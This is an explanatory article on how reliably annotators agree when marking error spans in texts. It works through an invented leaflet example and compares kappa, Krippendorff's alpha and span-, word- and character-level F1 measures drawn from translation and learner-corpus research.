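# How reliably people agree on where an error sits in a long text

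## Marking errors and rating whole texts

People can check the quality of a text by judging it as a whole, with a score, grade or rank, or by marking the words that are wrong. Teachers often do both to the same essay, translation researchers do both to machine output, and developers of AI systems use both to train and test their models. A person who reads a text and records such judgments under written instructions is an annotator (called a "coder" or "rater" in older work). Inter-annotator agreement is how closely independent annotators' judgments of the same text match. Agreement on marked errors is harder to measure than agreement on grades, because a mark has a place in the text as well as a meaning, and two people who think equally well of a text may still mark different words.

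Take an invented passage of forty words from a leaflet on local history:

> The bridge opened in 1932, after six years of work. Its designer, the engineer Anna Holm, died in 1934, two years before the opening. More than four hundred men was working on the site, and the arch was very unique.

Two annotators, Ines and Paul, read it separately, with no other record of the bridge to consult. Each gives it 70 out of 100. Their marks are below.

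| Problem | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| The dates conflict | "1932": wrong fact, serious | "1934": contradiction, serious |
| The verb does not fit its subject | "was": grammar, minor | "men was working": grammar, serious |
| "Unique" has a modifier | no mark | "very unique": style, minor |

The grades match exactly. Of the seven words that at least one of them marked, they share one.

### Six questions about the same passage

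Ines and Paul have answered six questions, and their answers to one do not settle their answers to the next.

1. Is there an error? Paul thinks "very unique" is one, since a thing is either unique or it isn't. Ines reads the phrase as ordinary English and leaves it alone.
2. Roughly where is it? Both notice that the dates cannot all be right. Ines would change the year of the opening and Paul the year of the death, so their marks fall in different sentences. They disagree about location.
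3. Exactly where does it begin and end? Both find the faulty verb, but Ines marks one word and Paul three. They agree about location and disagree about the boundary.
4. What kind of error is it? Ines files the trouble with the dates under wrong facts, Paul under contradictions.
5. How serious is it? The verb is a small matter to Ines and a serious one to Paul.
6. How good is the whole text? Here they agree. Their 70 is a holistic judgment: one score, grade or ranking for a whole text or passage.

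Each quoted stretch in the table is an error span, the text from a start point to an end point that an annotator marks as wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a mark as a start position, an end position, a category and an optional reason. The two positions fix location and boundary together, which helps to explain why people treat them as a single question. The category can record either the kind of error or its severity. In the translation data the paper uses, the only categories are "major" and "minor".

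Some projects remove part of the problem by dividing the text into pre-cut units, which may be sentences, clauses or single claims. Annotators only label each unit right or wrong. If the leaflet is cut into its three sentences, Ines and Paul both mark the third as wrong, so the data no longer show their disagreement about the extent of the verb error. Their disagreement about "very unique", which is in the same sentence, also disappears, although neither has changed their mind. The disagreement about the dates remains because it crosses a sentence break. Pre-cut units differ from segments, which are the pieces of text that annotators judge at one time, anywhere from a sentence to several paragraphs. Here, all forty words of the leaflet make up one segment.

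Real annotators disagree on the same points. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt asked professional translators to mark the shortest stretch of text containing each error in translated sentences. One Spanish sentence had *había sido* ("had been") where it needed *había ido* ("had gone"). One annotator marked *sido* and another marked both words. The sentence also clearly mistranslated "You're" as *Es* at the start of a quotation. Only one of three annotators marked this error, and Lommel and colleagues could justify three different categories for it, depending on how the annotator would have translated "You're".

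Agreement on this sentence depended heavily on what was scored. Two of the annotators agreed perfectly on which kinds of error it contained, but their agreement on which words were wrong was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for labelling texts, describes how people who choose their own stretches of text can partly agree. Two people can agree on a stretch's length and label but not its location, or on its location and length but not its label. Disagreement about location is common, at least in translation. *Agree to Disagree* (Popović, 2021) reports that annotators often highlighted different words for the same issue.

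All this matters more because a grade can't do the same job as marking errors. An editor can repair an error once it has been located. The leaflet's editor now knows to look up two dates, which the grade of 70 alone would not have suggested. A mark on particular words also explains the grade to the writer, and it gives a person or an AI system something more specific to learn from than a number.

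### Correcting for chance

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count the words that both people label the same way, as either marked or unmarked. Ines and Paul agree on 34 of the leaflet's forty words: the one that both marked and the 33 that both left unmarked. That is 85% agreement, which seems high given that they both marked only one of the seven words that at least one of them marked.

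Word-by-word agreement can be high even when annotators disagree about where the errors are, because most words in most texts are fine and annotators leave them unmarked. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives an example from a project that looked for mentions of renamed genes. The text had more than 19,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and only about 200 were part of such mentions. Two annotators who each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the text.

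Coefficients of the kappa family deal with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The top line is the agreement that the annotators reached beyond chance. The bottom line is the most they could have reached beyond chance. For the leaflet, observed agreement is 0.85. To get the expected agreement, suppose that each annotator had scattered the same number of marks at random. Ines marked 2 words of 40, a rate of 0.05, and Paul marked 6, a rate of 0.15. The probability that both would mark a given word is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The probability that both would leave it alone is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075. Together these make 0.815, so

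kappa = (0.85 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 0.19.

The 85% agreement is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation for the gene example gives a value just below zero.

More than one coefficient is called "kappa". The calculation above uses Cohen's version, which takes each annotator's own rate of marking. Fleiss's version pools everyone's marks into a single rate, here 0.10, and gives 0.17 instead of 0.19. Artstein and Poesio conclude in their survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that the choice seldom makes much difference in practice, and makes even less as the number of annotators grows.

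More usefully, they show that when the label "wrong" is rare and two annotators use it about equally often, kappa comes close to the share of one annotator's marked words that the other also marked. Long stretches of text that neither annotator marked therefore add almost nothing to the score. This suits error marking, because annotators can easily agree that the sound parts of a text contain no errors.

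Kappa needs a fixed list of items to compare. Treating each word as an item provides one, but it is rather crude because kappa then doesn't account for the distance between two marks. If Paul had marked the word next to Ines's "1932", the miss would have counted the same as his mark on "1934", fourteen words later. Kasner and colleagues don't use Cohen's kappa on freely placed spans, because annotators differ in both how many spans they mark and where they put them. Researchers have built other measures for that case.

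Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

With two labels and plenty of data, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa, but it is more flexible. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha can be used with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. This weighting matters for grades, because two teachers who give an essay 2 and 3 are closer than two who give it 1 and 4. For scores, alpha squares the differences, so the first disagreement counts as 1 and the second as 9. In Krippendorff's example, four people assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with a few values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, so that any mismatch is as bad as any other, and 0.849 if they are treated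 as scores.

The second calculation in that example gave credit for near misses, but the annotators agreed no more than before. Word-by-word marking allows no such credit because each word is either marked or unmarked. An alpha for grades and a kappa for marked words are both corrected for chance and have a maximum of 1, but a gap between them may reflect this difference in calculation as well as how well the annotators agreed.

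### How high is high enough

Values of Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 and above are commonly considered satisfactory, while values from 0.667 (often rounded to 0.67) up to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives these bands and describes anything lower as poor agreement.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the figure of 0.8 to a comment Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, a field in which researchers label texts by hand and then look for correlations between the labels. He observed that such correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability fell below 0.8, which concerns only one use of one kind of data. In 1996 Carletta brought the convention into computational linguistics, where it came to be applied more rigidly. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original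 description of the lower limit was "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 he thought even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale, on which anything above 0.4 is at least moderate agreement.

A single coefficient can hide very uneven agreement, whatever threshold is chosen. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Their overall alpha was 0.786, comfortably above 0.667. Alpha was 0.794 on replies in which the character tried to answer the question, but only 0.097, hardly better than chance, on those in which it dodged the question, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell an answer from an evasion, which was enough to keep the overall alpha high, but they could not reliably tell a better evasion from a worse one. The 0.667 threshold is therefore a reasonable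 prompt to look harder at the data, but reaching it does not show that annotators agree on the particular distinction someone cares about, and a good alpha for grading whole texts does not show that they agree when marking errors.

### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether people give the same answer, rather than validity, which is whether the answer is right. Krippendorff makes finer distinctions. Stability means that one person repeats their own judgments on a second reading, replicability means that different people working independently reach the same judgments, and accuracy means that the judgments match a trusted standard. Inter-annotator agreement is evidence of replicability. Evidence of accuracy would be better, but a trusted standard seldom exists, and if one existed for the whole text, there would be little reason to pay annotators to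 produce another.

Replicability also requires annotators to work from the same written instructions without conferring. Krippendorff warns that recruiting close acquaintances, training annotators without documenting how, or settling doubtful cases by consensus raises agreement without making the process easier for strangers to repeat.

Suppose the parish records turn up and date the opening to 1932 and Anna Holm's death to 1930. Then Paul was right to mark "1934" as an error and Ines was wrong to mark "1932", but their identical grades could not have revealed this. Had both marked "1932", they would have agreed perfectly and both been wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, who may tell the same story because they share the same prejudice.

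Artstein sets out the usual argument for measuring agreement anyway, which is that reliability is necessary for correctness, though not sufficient. The instructions are supposed to define one correct annotation for each text. Researchers have no independent record of that annotation, so they check whether the annotators agree, because annotators who disagree can't all be right. The argument is sound as long as there is one correct annotation. For a grammar slip like "men was", good instructions can nearly guarantee this by fixing in advance how many words to mark. But Popović concludes that when a translation problem runs across several words or a whole phrase, differences between annotators are not necessarily mistakes and belong to the task itself. The same is true of the leaflet's dates. Changing either year would make the passage consistent, and neither Ines nor Paul has misread it, since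 only the parish records could show which year is wrong.

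## What it means for an error to have a location

The leaflet's dates would be consistent if either year were changed, or if Anna Holm died two years after the opening instead of before it. Each repair changes only one word, so the wrong word could be "1932", "1934" or "before".

The location of an error is the part of the text that has to change to produce a given corrected version, so it depends on the correction. An error with only one acceptable correction usually has one location. If two acceptable corrections change different words, the error has two locations, and annotators who mark different words can both be right.

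### The correction behind the mark

In research on language learners' writing, a target hypothesis is the correct version of a sentence that an annotator assumes when marking errors. Reznicek, Lüdeling and Hirschmann, in *Competing Target Hypotheses in the Falko Corpus*, point out that nobody can annotate an error without assuming one, although many annotators never write theirs down. They describe a 2008 study in which Lüdeling asked five practising teachers of German as a foreign language to mark the errors in several learner sentences and write out a corrected version of each. No sentence received the same correction from all five. The teachers also differed considerably in how many errors they marked and of what types, because they had corrected the sentences differently. The study was too small to show how common such differences are. Because Lüdeling collected the corrections as well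 as the marks, she could see why the marks differed, which isn't possible in most annotation projects.

Some corrections differ because people apply different standards, and the same sentence can have more errors under a stricter one. Reznicek and colleagues discuss a learner's sentence about Billie Jean King, "woh was Tenniswoman in the 80". Someone who corrects only spelling will change "woh", "Tenniswoman" and "80". Someone who also corrects grammar will add an "a" before "tennis woman", and someone who corrects vocabulary too will change "tennis woman" to "tennis player".

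People who apply the same standard may still locate an error in different words, because some errors can be repaired in more than one place. Dobrić and Sigott (2014), in *Towards an Error Taxonomy for Student Writing*, give the example "We have get there", which can be repaired by changing "have" to "could" or "get" to "got". Di Nuovo, De Paolis and colleagues (2024), in *Error identification, correction and tagging*, describe two trained annotators who repaired a learner's Italian phrase differently. The learner had written *ho rimasto de leggere*, which combines the wrong auxiliary verb with *rimasto* ("stayed"). One annotator changed the auxiliary, giving *sono rimasto a leggere* ("I stayed reading"). The other kept the auxiliary and changed the verb, giving *ho continuato a leggere* ("I went on reading"). Both knew that the verb phrase was wrong, but a word-by-word comparison of their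 marks counts two disagreements, one on *ho* and one on *rimasto*.

### Domain and extent

In 1991 the linguist Paul Lennon distinguished two meanings of "where the error is". An error's domain is how much context someone has to examine to see it, and its extent is the words they would have to change to fix it. According to Picot's (2023) doctoral thesis, *The Design and Implementation of a Framework for the Analysis of Lexical Errors*, Lennon drew this distinction to make identifying errors more systematic. He was studying the spoken English of advanced German learners, and about 30% of the errors he considered were borderline. A panel of nine educated expert speakers could not agree on them either.

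Dobrić and Sigott draw much the same distinction, using the terms "scope" and "substance", and let each range from a single word to a whole text. For a misspelling such as "atraktions", both are one word. One student wrote "I hope I did that well" about a test that the previous sentence places in the following week. The sentence is correct by itself, so the domain of the error is at least two sentences, but its extent may be only a word or two.

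The three repairs to the leaflet's dates have the same domain, since a reader needs both sentences to notice the conflict, but different extents. Ines and Paul had both seen the error's domain but disagreed about its extent. A project that collects only the extent will record them as having found different errors.

Projects also differ in which words they ask annotators to mark. Di Nuovo and colleagues compare how two large collections of learner English treat "possibility to leave", where the learner should have written "possibility of leaving". Annotators of the International Corpus of Learner English mark all three words, because the noun "possibility" makes "to leave" wrong, while annotators of the Cambridge Learner Corpus mark only "to leave". Neither practice is mistaken, but an annotator trained on one collection would seem to disagree with one trained on the other.

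Identifying an error may require looking beyond the text. Popović's annotators marked errors in machine translations of English user reviews into Croatian and Serbian, sometimes with the English in front of them and sometimes without. A few translations contained passages unrelated to the original. When annotators could see the English, the words that two of them marked in these passages overlapped by 85.7%, where 0% means no shared words and 100% means identical marks. Without the English, the overlap was zero because one annotator found the passages perfectly comprehensible. Popović warns that these passages were too rare for the exact figures to mean much.

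### Harder cases

You can correct "The cat walk" by changing either the noun or the verb. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) uses a Croatian version of this mismatch, *Mačka hodaju*, as an example of a bad translation of "The cats walk". Someone who reads only the Croatian could change either word, but the English original has several cats, so the noun has to change. Similarly, "more than four hundred" in the leaflet rules out a single man, so "was" is the only sensible word to change in "men was working". This helps to explain why Ines and Paul both found the right place.

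When two parts of a text are inconsistent, there is often no basis for deciding which one is the error. One review in Popović's data mentioned the game *Last Night on Earth* and then its abbreviation, LNOE. The machine translated the full name but left the abbreviation in English. One annotator preferred the original name and marked the translated title, while the other preferred a translation and marked the abbreviation.

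An omission has no words to mark, so annotators have to put the mark somewhere else. The scheme that Di Nuovo and colleagues used puts it on the next word. If a learner writes "You are best", annotators mark the missing "the" on "best", even though that word is correct. They mark the missing full stop there too, because no word follows it. Popović's annotators could insert a symbol for missing words, but used it in different ways. For a gap of several words, some inserted one symbol, some inserted one per word, and some inserted two however long the gap was. Others highlighted the correct words around the gap. Their overlap on omissions was 34.7% even with the English in view, compared with 83.6% on mistranslated words.

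Missing support for a claim is an omission too. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) describes annotators looking for unsupported claims in research papers. One passage mentioned two language models, with a citation only after the second. Three of the four annotators marked the name of the first model, and the fourth marked nothing.

One wrong word can mean that other words need correcting too. In Di Nuovo and colleagues' data, a learner describing a comic strip wrote that a man was sitting *sul banco*. A *banco* can be a church pew or a school desk, but the strip shows a park, and a park bench is a *panchina*. *Panchina* is feminine, so *sul* ("on the") has to become *sulla*. The annotators' rules required them to mark both words. But *sul* was correct beside *banco*, so someone who wanted to mark only the original mistake would not mark *sul*. Two people could therefore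 agree on every word of the corrected sentence and still disagree about how many errors the original contained.

Word order causes a similar problem. A learner of German wrote *Und dann jede bekommt eine finanzielle Entlohnung* ("And then everyone receives a financial reward"). German normally allows only one element before the main verb, so the sentence should begin *Und dann bekommt jede*. An annotator can produce this same correction by moving *jede* to the right or *bekommt* to the left. A full written correction therefore doesn't settle the location of a word-order error, and annotators also need a rule about which word to treat as having moved.

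A paragraph can make a false claim even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a leaflet reported that the council cut the bridge's safety budget, that a scaffold collapsed the next year, and that the council never published its inquiry. If the scaffold stood on a different site, the paragraph would mislead its readers. The writer could fix it by adding the scaffold's location, which changes no existing words, or by deleting the sentence about the collapse. The error's domain is therefore the whole paragraph, while its extent is anything from nothing to a sentence. Annotators have some difficulty even when the false statements are explicit. In *MisSpans* (2026), a study of fake news, two annotators marked the false parts of stories. They mostly agreed on which pieces of a story were false, but much less on the exact words.

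An argument can fail without containing a false statement. An example is "Every bridge that Holm designed has a single arch. The Mill Lane bridge has a single arch, so Holm designed it." The conclusion doesn't follow. The writer could fix this by strengthening the first premise to say that *only* Holm's bridges have a single arch, or by weakening the conclusion to say that Holm *may* have designed the bridge. An annotator could therefore reasonably mark the premise, the conclusion, the word "so", or the whole argument. Dobrić and Sigott allow for errors whose scope and substance are both the whole text, such as sentences in the wrong order. Marking the whole text would be accurate for these errors, but it would give the writer little more help than a low grade.

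### What happened with professional translators

Lommel and colleagues tested how well people agree on location under fairly favourable conditions. They took 150 sentences for each of four translation directions, to and from English with Spanish and German. Most were machine translations from WMT, an annual campaign for evaluating translation systems. They chose "near misses", which needed only one to three edits, so that errors would seldom overlap. Three to five professional translators marked each set. The translators were told to mark the shortest possible span, and they had written guidelines, a training webinar and the chance to ask questions.

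Lommel and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair of annotators, over the words and the types of error assigned to those words. They compared the results with the kappas from WMT's 2011 to 2013 evaluations, in which people judged whole sentences.

| Direction | Marked errors | Whole-sentence judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| English to Spanish | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| German to English | 0.29 | 0.38 |
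| English to German | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The average kappa for marked errors was 0.30. Agreement on whole sentences was also low, though it was higher than agreement on the marks in three of the four translation directions and slightly lower for English to Spanish. The table doesn't show how much agreement is lost by asking people for a location, because the annotators, the labels and many of the sentences were different. The kappas for marked errors were also lower partly because annotators had to agree on the type of error as well as the place. Still, professionals with training and easy material agreed only modestly on their marks.

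Overall, annotators disagreed most often about the exact spans of word-order errors, and German-to-English translation accounts for much of this. In that language pair, they placed word-order errors differently in 24.2% of the cases compared, but disagreed in only 8.9% about whether a sentence had a word-order error at all. In some other language pairs, they disagreed more about the spans of other errors, such as terminology errors in English to Spanish and general grammar errors in English to German. The figures for span disagreement may be slightly too high because they include pairs of marks on unrelated errors of the same type.

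The Spanish sentence with *había sido*, described earlier, also contained a word-order error. It began *Un primer año estudiante de PPE*, a word-for-word rendering of "a first-year PPE student". (PPE is a degree in philosophy, politics and economics.) One annotator marked *primer año estudiante*, and another included *de PPE*. The phrase can be corrected equally well to *estudiante de primer año de PPE*, which keeps *de PPE* at the end, or to *estudiante de PPE de primer año*, which moves it earlier. Lommel and colleagues suggest that the annotators agreed on the problem but had different corrections in mind, so each may have marked the shortest span that their own correction required. This is plausible, but nobody can check it because the annotators didn't write out their corrections.

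Different corrections don't explain why one annotator marked *sido* and the other *había sido*, because both would presumably have changed the text to *había ido*. Lommel and colleagues think the first annotator may have seen a wrong word and the second a wrong verb phrase.

### Four reasons for a mismatch

If Ines and Paul explained their corrections to each other after marking a text, their explanations would usually show which of four causes had led to a mismatch.

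If Paul looked at one of Ines's marks and said he had missed the error, their disagreement came from an oversight. Spelling mistakes are easy to miss because practised readers take in whole words. One of Di Nuovo and colleagues' annotators, for example, read past *all'improviso*, which should have a double *v*. When the two annotators went through their disagreements together, they decided that about 40% were only apparent, caused by distraction or by the format for recording corrections. They had worked fast, in one session, so other projects may have fewer slips. Two people reviewing their work together may also persuade each other, in which case the 40% would include some real differences of opinion.

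If Paul understood the mark but still wouldn't have made it, he has a different threshold for what counts as an error. Thresholds vary widely. In *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, Carl and Toledo Báez (2019) had people mark errors in machine translations of six short English texts, 847 words in all. Sixteen translation students each marked between 28 and 144 errors in the Chinese version, and eight professional translators each marked between 40 and 156 in the Spanish. Some of that range must be oversight, but a professional is unlikely to have overlooked three quarters of the errors in a short text. Someone who marks 40 errors can't closely match someone who marks 156, however carefully both read.

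People may even agree on which words are relevant but disagree about whether they are bad enough to count as an error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified labelling the post hateful or merely offensive. The highlighted words overlapped as much between annotators who chose different labels as between those who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label. Values matter more in judging hate speech than in judging grammar, but an annotator deciding whether "very unique" is acceptable faces a similar choice.

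Ines and Paul might also accept the same correction but highlight different numbers of words, giving the same error different boundaries. Carl and Toledo Báez's texts included the headline "Killer nurse receives four life sentences", in which the machine had translated "sentences" in the grammatical sense. All sixteen students annotating the Chinese saw that this was wrong. Four treated "life sentences" as a single unit, so their error covered both words, while the other twelve treated the words separately. Such choices can be personal habits. In *MockConf* (2025), a collection of student interpreting that annotators divided into labelled spans, one annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as everyone else's.

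Finally, each might agree that the other's correction works just as well. The location is then indeterminate, because the text and the available evidence allow more than one answer. The leaflet's dates, "We have get there" and the PPE student are examples.

The marks alone seldom show why two annotators disagree. If one marks *ho* and the other marks *rimasto*, each may have missed what the other saw, or they may have had two good corrections in mind. The only way to tell is to see their corrections or ask them. A disagreement can also have more than one cause, as when one annotator has a low threshold for calling something an error and also marks long spans.

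### When disagreement is noise, and when instructions can settle it

Disagreement caused by oversights can fairly be treated as noise, meaning random variation around a right answer that more care or more annotators would reveal. Other causes of disagreement are commonly treated the same way, but the description fits them less well. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement from systematic disagreement, caused by things like ambiguous instructions or an annotator's stable biases, and from cases where people give different but equally valid labels. Differences in thresholds and boundary habits are mostly systematic. Averaging over more annotators would hide these differences without revealing a correct threshold, since there may not be one.

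Popović uses the marks themselves to argue that annotators can validly disagree. Her annotators were free to highlight anything they found wrong, and she then identified the linguistic problem behind each mark. Overlap was above 80% for problems that usually involve one or two words, such as untranslated words and mistranslations. It was lower for problems that run through a phrase or a sentence, such as negation (63.4%) and word order (60.4%). Her explanation is that annotators who can see the original each have their own correct translation in mind and mark errors against it. A wrong word usually has one obvious place, but a badly negated sentence can be repaired in many ways, so annotators may mark different parts of it.

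Popović could find no underlying linguistic problem with about a quarter of the words that annotators marked when they could see the English. Some were correct words caught up in a long highlight, and others were marked because of personal taste. Overlap on these words was only 19.7%. Clearer instructions about where a highlight should start and end, and how serious a problem must be to be marked, might have reduced both kinds of marking.

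The main reply to the argument for valid disagreement is that annotators disagree at least partly because the task is underspecified, rather than because language is inherently ambiguous. Popović cites Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti for this view and accepts it for several kinds of problem. For omissions, she suggests one symbol for every word of the original that the translation leaves out. For names, annotators could mark every untranslated film title. For verbs, they could mark each incorrect part of the verb phrase and nothing else. She proposes these rules without testing them, but they address differences that plainly come from missing conventions, since nothing about Croatian determines how many symbols should mark a three-word gap.

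Instructions can also specify which of several good corrections to choose. Under the guidelines for Falko, the collection of learner German that Reznicek and colleagues describe, annotators correct sentences like *Und dann jede bekommt* by leaving the verb where it is and moving the word on its left. When the article, adjective and noun in a phrase don't match, they change the adjective first, then the article if necessary, and keep the noun if at all possible. Annotators who follow these rules will agree even about indeterminate cases. Reznicek and colleagues say that the rules exist so that researchers can find similar errors with the same search, and that they make no claim about what went on in the learner's mind. They add that even very detailed guidelines never determine the correction completely. This is also true of much narrower tasks. *Annotating Orthographic Target Hypotheses in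 a German L1 Learner Corpus* reports high agreement among annotators who corrected only the spelling in children's texts, but they still differed occasionally despite detailed guidelines.

So the case for better instructions is strongest where the choice makes no difference to anyone, as with the number of symbols in a gap or whether to include *había*. Where the competing corrections would leave the reader with different beliefs, the disagreement is better described as valid. For example, a rule to mark the later of two conflicting years would make Ines and Paul agree perfectly on "1934". But the leaflet's editor might then check only the year of Holm's death, find that it was right, and have no mark pointing to the opening.

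## How agreement on marked passages is measured

Researchers have several ways of measuring how closely two sets of freely placed marks match, and these can give very different results for the same marks. Suppose annotators A and B read a 20-word text. A marks words 5–6 as an error. B marks words 5–8 as one error and word 15 as another. They agree that the text is faulty and roughly where one error is, but disagree about where that error ends and whether word 15 is an error. Their agreement is 0 on one measure, 0.85 on another, and in between on the rest.

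### Precision, recall and F1

Most of these measures start from two fractions. If A's marks are the reference, precision is the share of B's marks that match A's, and recall is the share of A's marks that B matched. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. Someone who marks nearly every word will have excellent recall but poor precision, and so a low F1.

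Precision and recall normally test a system against a set of right answers, which neither annotator can supply. F1 is the same whichever annotator is treated as the reference, because switching the reference only swaps precision and recall. Precision and recall are still worth reporting alongside F1, which doesn't show whether one annotator marks more than the other. If A's marks are the reference, low precision and high recall mean that B marks more than A.

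To calculate any of this, someone has to decide whether to count spans, words or characters, and what counts as a match.

### Counting spans

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts two spans as matching only if they start and end in the same places. A and B have no matching spans under this rule, so their exact-match F1 is 0. It would also be 0 if B had marked only word 20. Exact match therefore scores a disagreement about boundaries the same as a complete disagreement about location.

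The loosest rule is that two spans match if they overlap at all. A's only span overlaps one of B's two, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. This rule ignores how much the spans overlap, so if B had marked the whole text as a single error, F1 would be 1.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, recommend giving partial credit for each span. The procedure is as follows.

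1. Pair A's spans with B's. Spans can be paired only if they overlap, and each can belong to only one pair.
2. For each pair, divide the length of the overlap by the length of B's span to get its precision, and by the length of A's span to get its recall.
3. Add up the precisions and divide by the number of spans B marked. Add up the recalls and divide by the number A marked. Spans without a partner therefore count as zero.
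4. Calculate F1 from the two results. If the spans can be paired in more than one way, use the pairing that gives the highest F1.

A's span and B's longer span share two words, so the pair's precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2. B marked two spans, which makes overall precision 0.5/2 = 0.25. Overall recall is 1, and F1 is 0.40. (Perrella and colleagues measure length in characters, but words make the example simpler.)

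Partial credit still gives nothing for marks that are close but don't overlap, such as marks on neighbouring words. The kind of error and its severity also don't affect the score unless researchers add a rule for them. Kasner and colleagues calculate a similar measure twice, once for all overlapping spans and once for only those with the same category. The difference between the two results shows how much of the disagreement is about the category.

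### Counting words or characters

Another approach is to compare the individual words that each annotator marked instead of whole spans. If A marked two words and B marked five, including both of A's, then B's precision measured against A is 2/5, recall is 1 and word F1 is 0.57. Character F1 is the same calculation with characters, which is useful for languages such as Chinese and Japanese that don't put spaces between words.

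Word F1 is higher than the partial-credit figure here because it weights errors by their length. B's mark on word 15 is one of two errors but only one of five marked words, so A's failure to mark it counts for less. Perrella and colleagues object to this weighting. In the two annotation schemes translation researchers use most, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) and ESA (Error Span Annotation), each span stands for one error, and annotators judge its severity separately from its length. A wrong digit in a medicine dose could be far more serious than a clumsy fifteen-word clause.

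Character F1 also gives long words more weight than short ones. For the leaflet about the bridge, Ines and Paul's word F1 is 0.25, but their character F1 is 0.16, partly because Paul alone marked "working" and "unique". Perrella and colleagues' measure has the same bias, though they think the effect is negligible.

Character F1 also ignores how many errors were marked. In an example from Perrella and colleagues, the reference marks "The", "quick" and "fox" as three separate errors in "The quick brown fox jumps". If an annotator marks "The quick" as one error and "fox" as another, character F1 is 0.96, because the only difference is the space between "The" and "quick". Partial-credit F1 is 0.72, because "The quick" can be paired with only one of the two shorter spans. An annotator who marked each of the eleven letters in the three words as a separate error would get a perfect character F1,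 although MQM would count eleven errors instead of three. Perrella and colleagues don't say that either approach is always better. Pairing spans makes sense if the number of errors matters, while counting characters may be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts of a text need attention.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared the spans marked by five automatic error finders with those marked by professional translators and linguists. They counted two spans as a match if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter span. This is less strict than it seems, because a one-word mark anywhere inside a ten-word mark counts as a match. Like any-overlap matching, the rule doesn't penalise a mark for being too long.

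The language model GPT-5.2 scored highest of the five, with an F1 of 0.55 under this rule and a character F1 of 0.48. Second place depended on the measure. xCOMET-XXL, a model trained to find translation errors, led the language model Mistral-Large by 0.28 to 0.23 on spans but trailed it by 0.26 to 0.28 on characters. These differences are small, and Thellmann and colleagues also averaged the two sets of figures differently.

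### The same marks in a longer text

A and B agree on 17 of the 20 words, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.50. If the same marks appeared in a text of 200 words, raw agreement would rise to 0.985 and kappa to about 0.57. Word F1 would still be 0.57, because it uses only the marked words.

Raw agreement rises because A and B agree on 180 more words that neither marked. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends calculating agreement separately for each label when one of them is rare. In its example, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, as A and B do. The obstetricians agree that six recordings are abnormal, whereas A and B agree on only two wrong words. Agreement on the "abnormal" label is 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 3) = 0.80, compared with 0.57 for A and B on the "wrong" label.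 This calculation, which medical researchers call positive agreement, is the same as F1.

Calculating kappa requires the number of cases that both people left unmarked. Hripcsak and Rothschild argued in 2005 that F1, which doesn't require this number, suits tasks in which nobody can count those cases. Evans (2025) explains in *F-measure* that marking passages is one of these tasks. Different people would divide even a short text differently, so it has no definite number of unmarked passages.

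Hripcsak and Rothschild also noted that kappa approaches F1 as the number of cases neither rater marked grows. In Evans's example, two raters both mark 227 items, one alone marks another 31, and the other alone marks another 50. Their F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 if both leave 192 items unmarked, but about 0.848 if both leave 39,992 unmarked.

The reason is that kappa on words is simply word F1 after a correction for chance. If A marked 10% of the words at random and B marked 25%, their expected F1 would be about

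2 × 0.10 × 0.25 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.143.

Kappa is the actual F1's progress from this value towards 1:

(0.571 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.50

In the longer text, A marked 1% of the words and B marked 2.5%, so the F1 expected by chance is only 0.014. Kappa subtracts chance agreement, so here it nearly equals F1. Most long texts have few marked words, so the choice between kappa and word F1 matters less for them than the choice between counting words and counting spans.

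Some attempts to put F1 on the same scale as kappa assume too high a level of chance agreement. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a review of agreement measures, treats an F1 of 0.5 as neutral and proposes adjusting the score to 2 × F1 − 1. Chance would produce an F1 of 0.5 if both annotators marked half of the words, but people who mark errors usually mark far fewer. The adjustment would turn A and B's 0.57 into 0.14, which looks close to neutral, although they agree much better than chance in both texts.

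### Krippendorff's unitizing alpha

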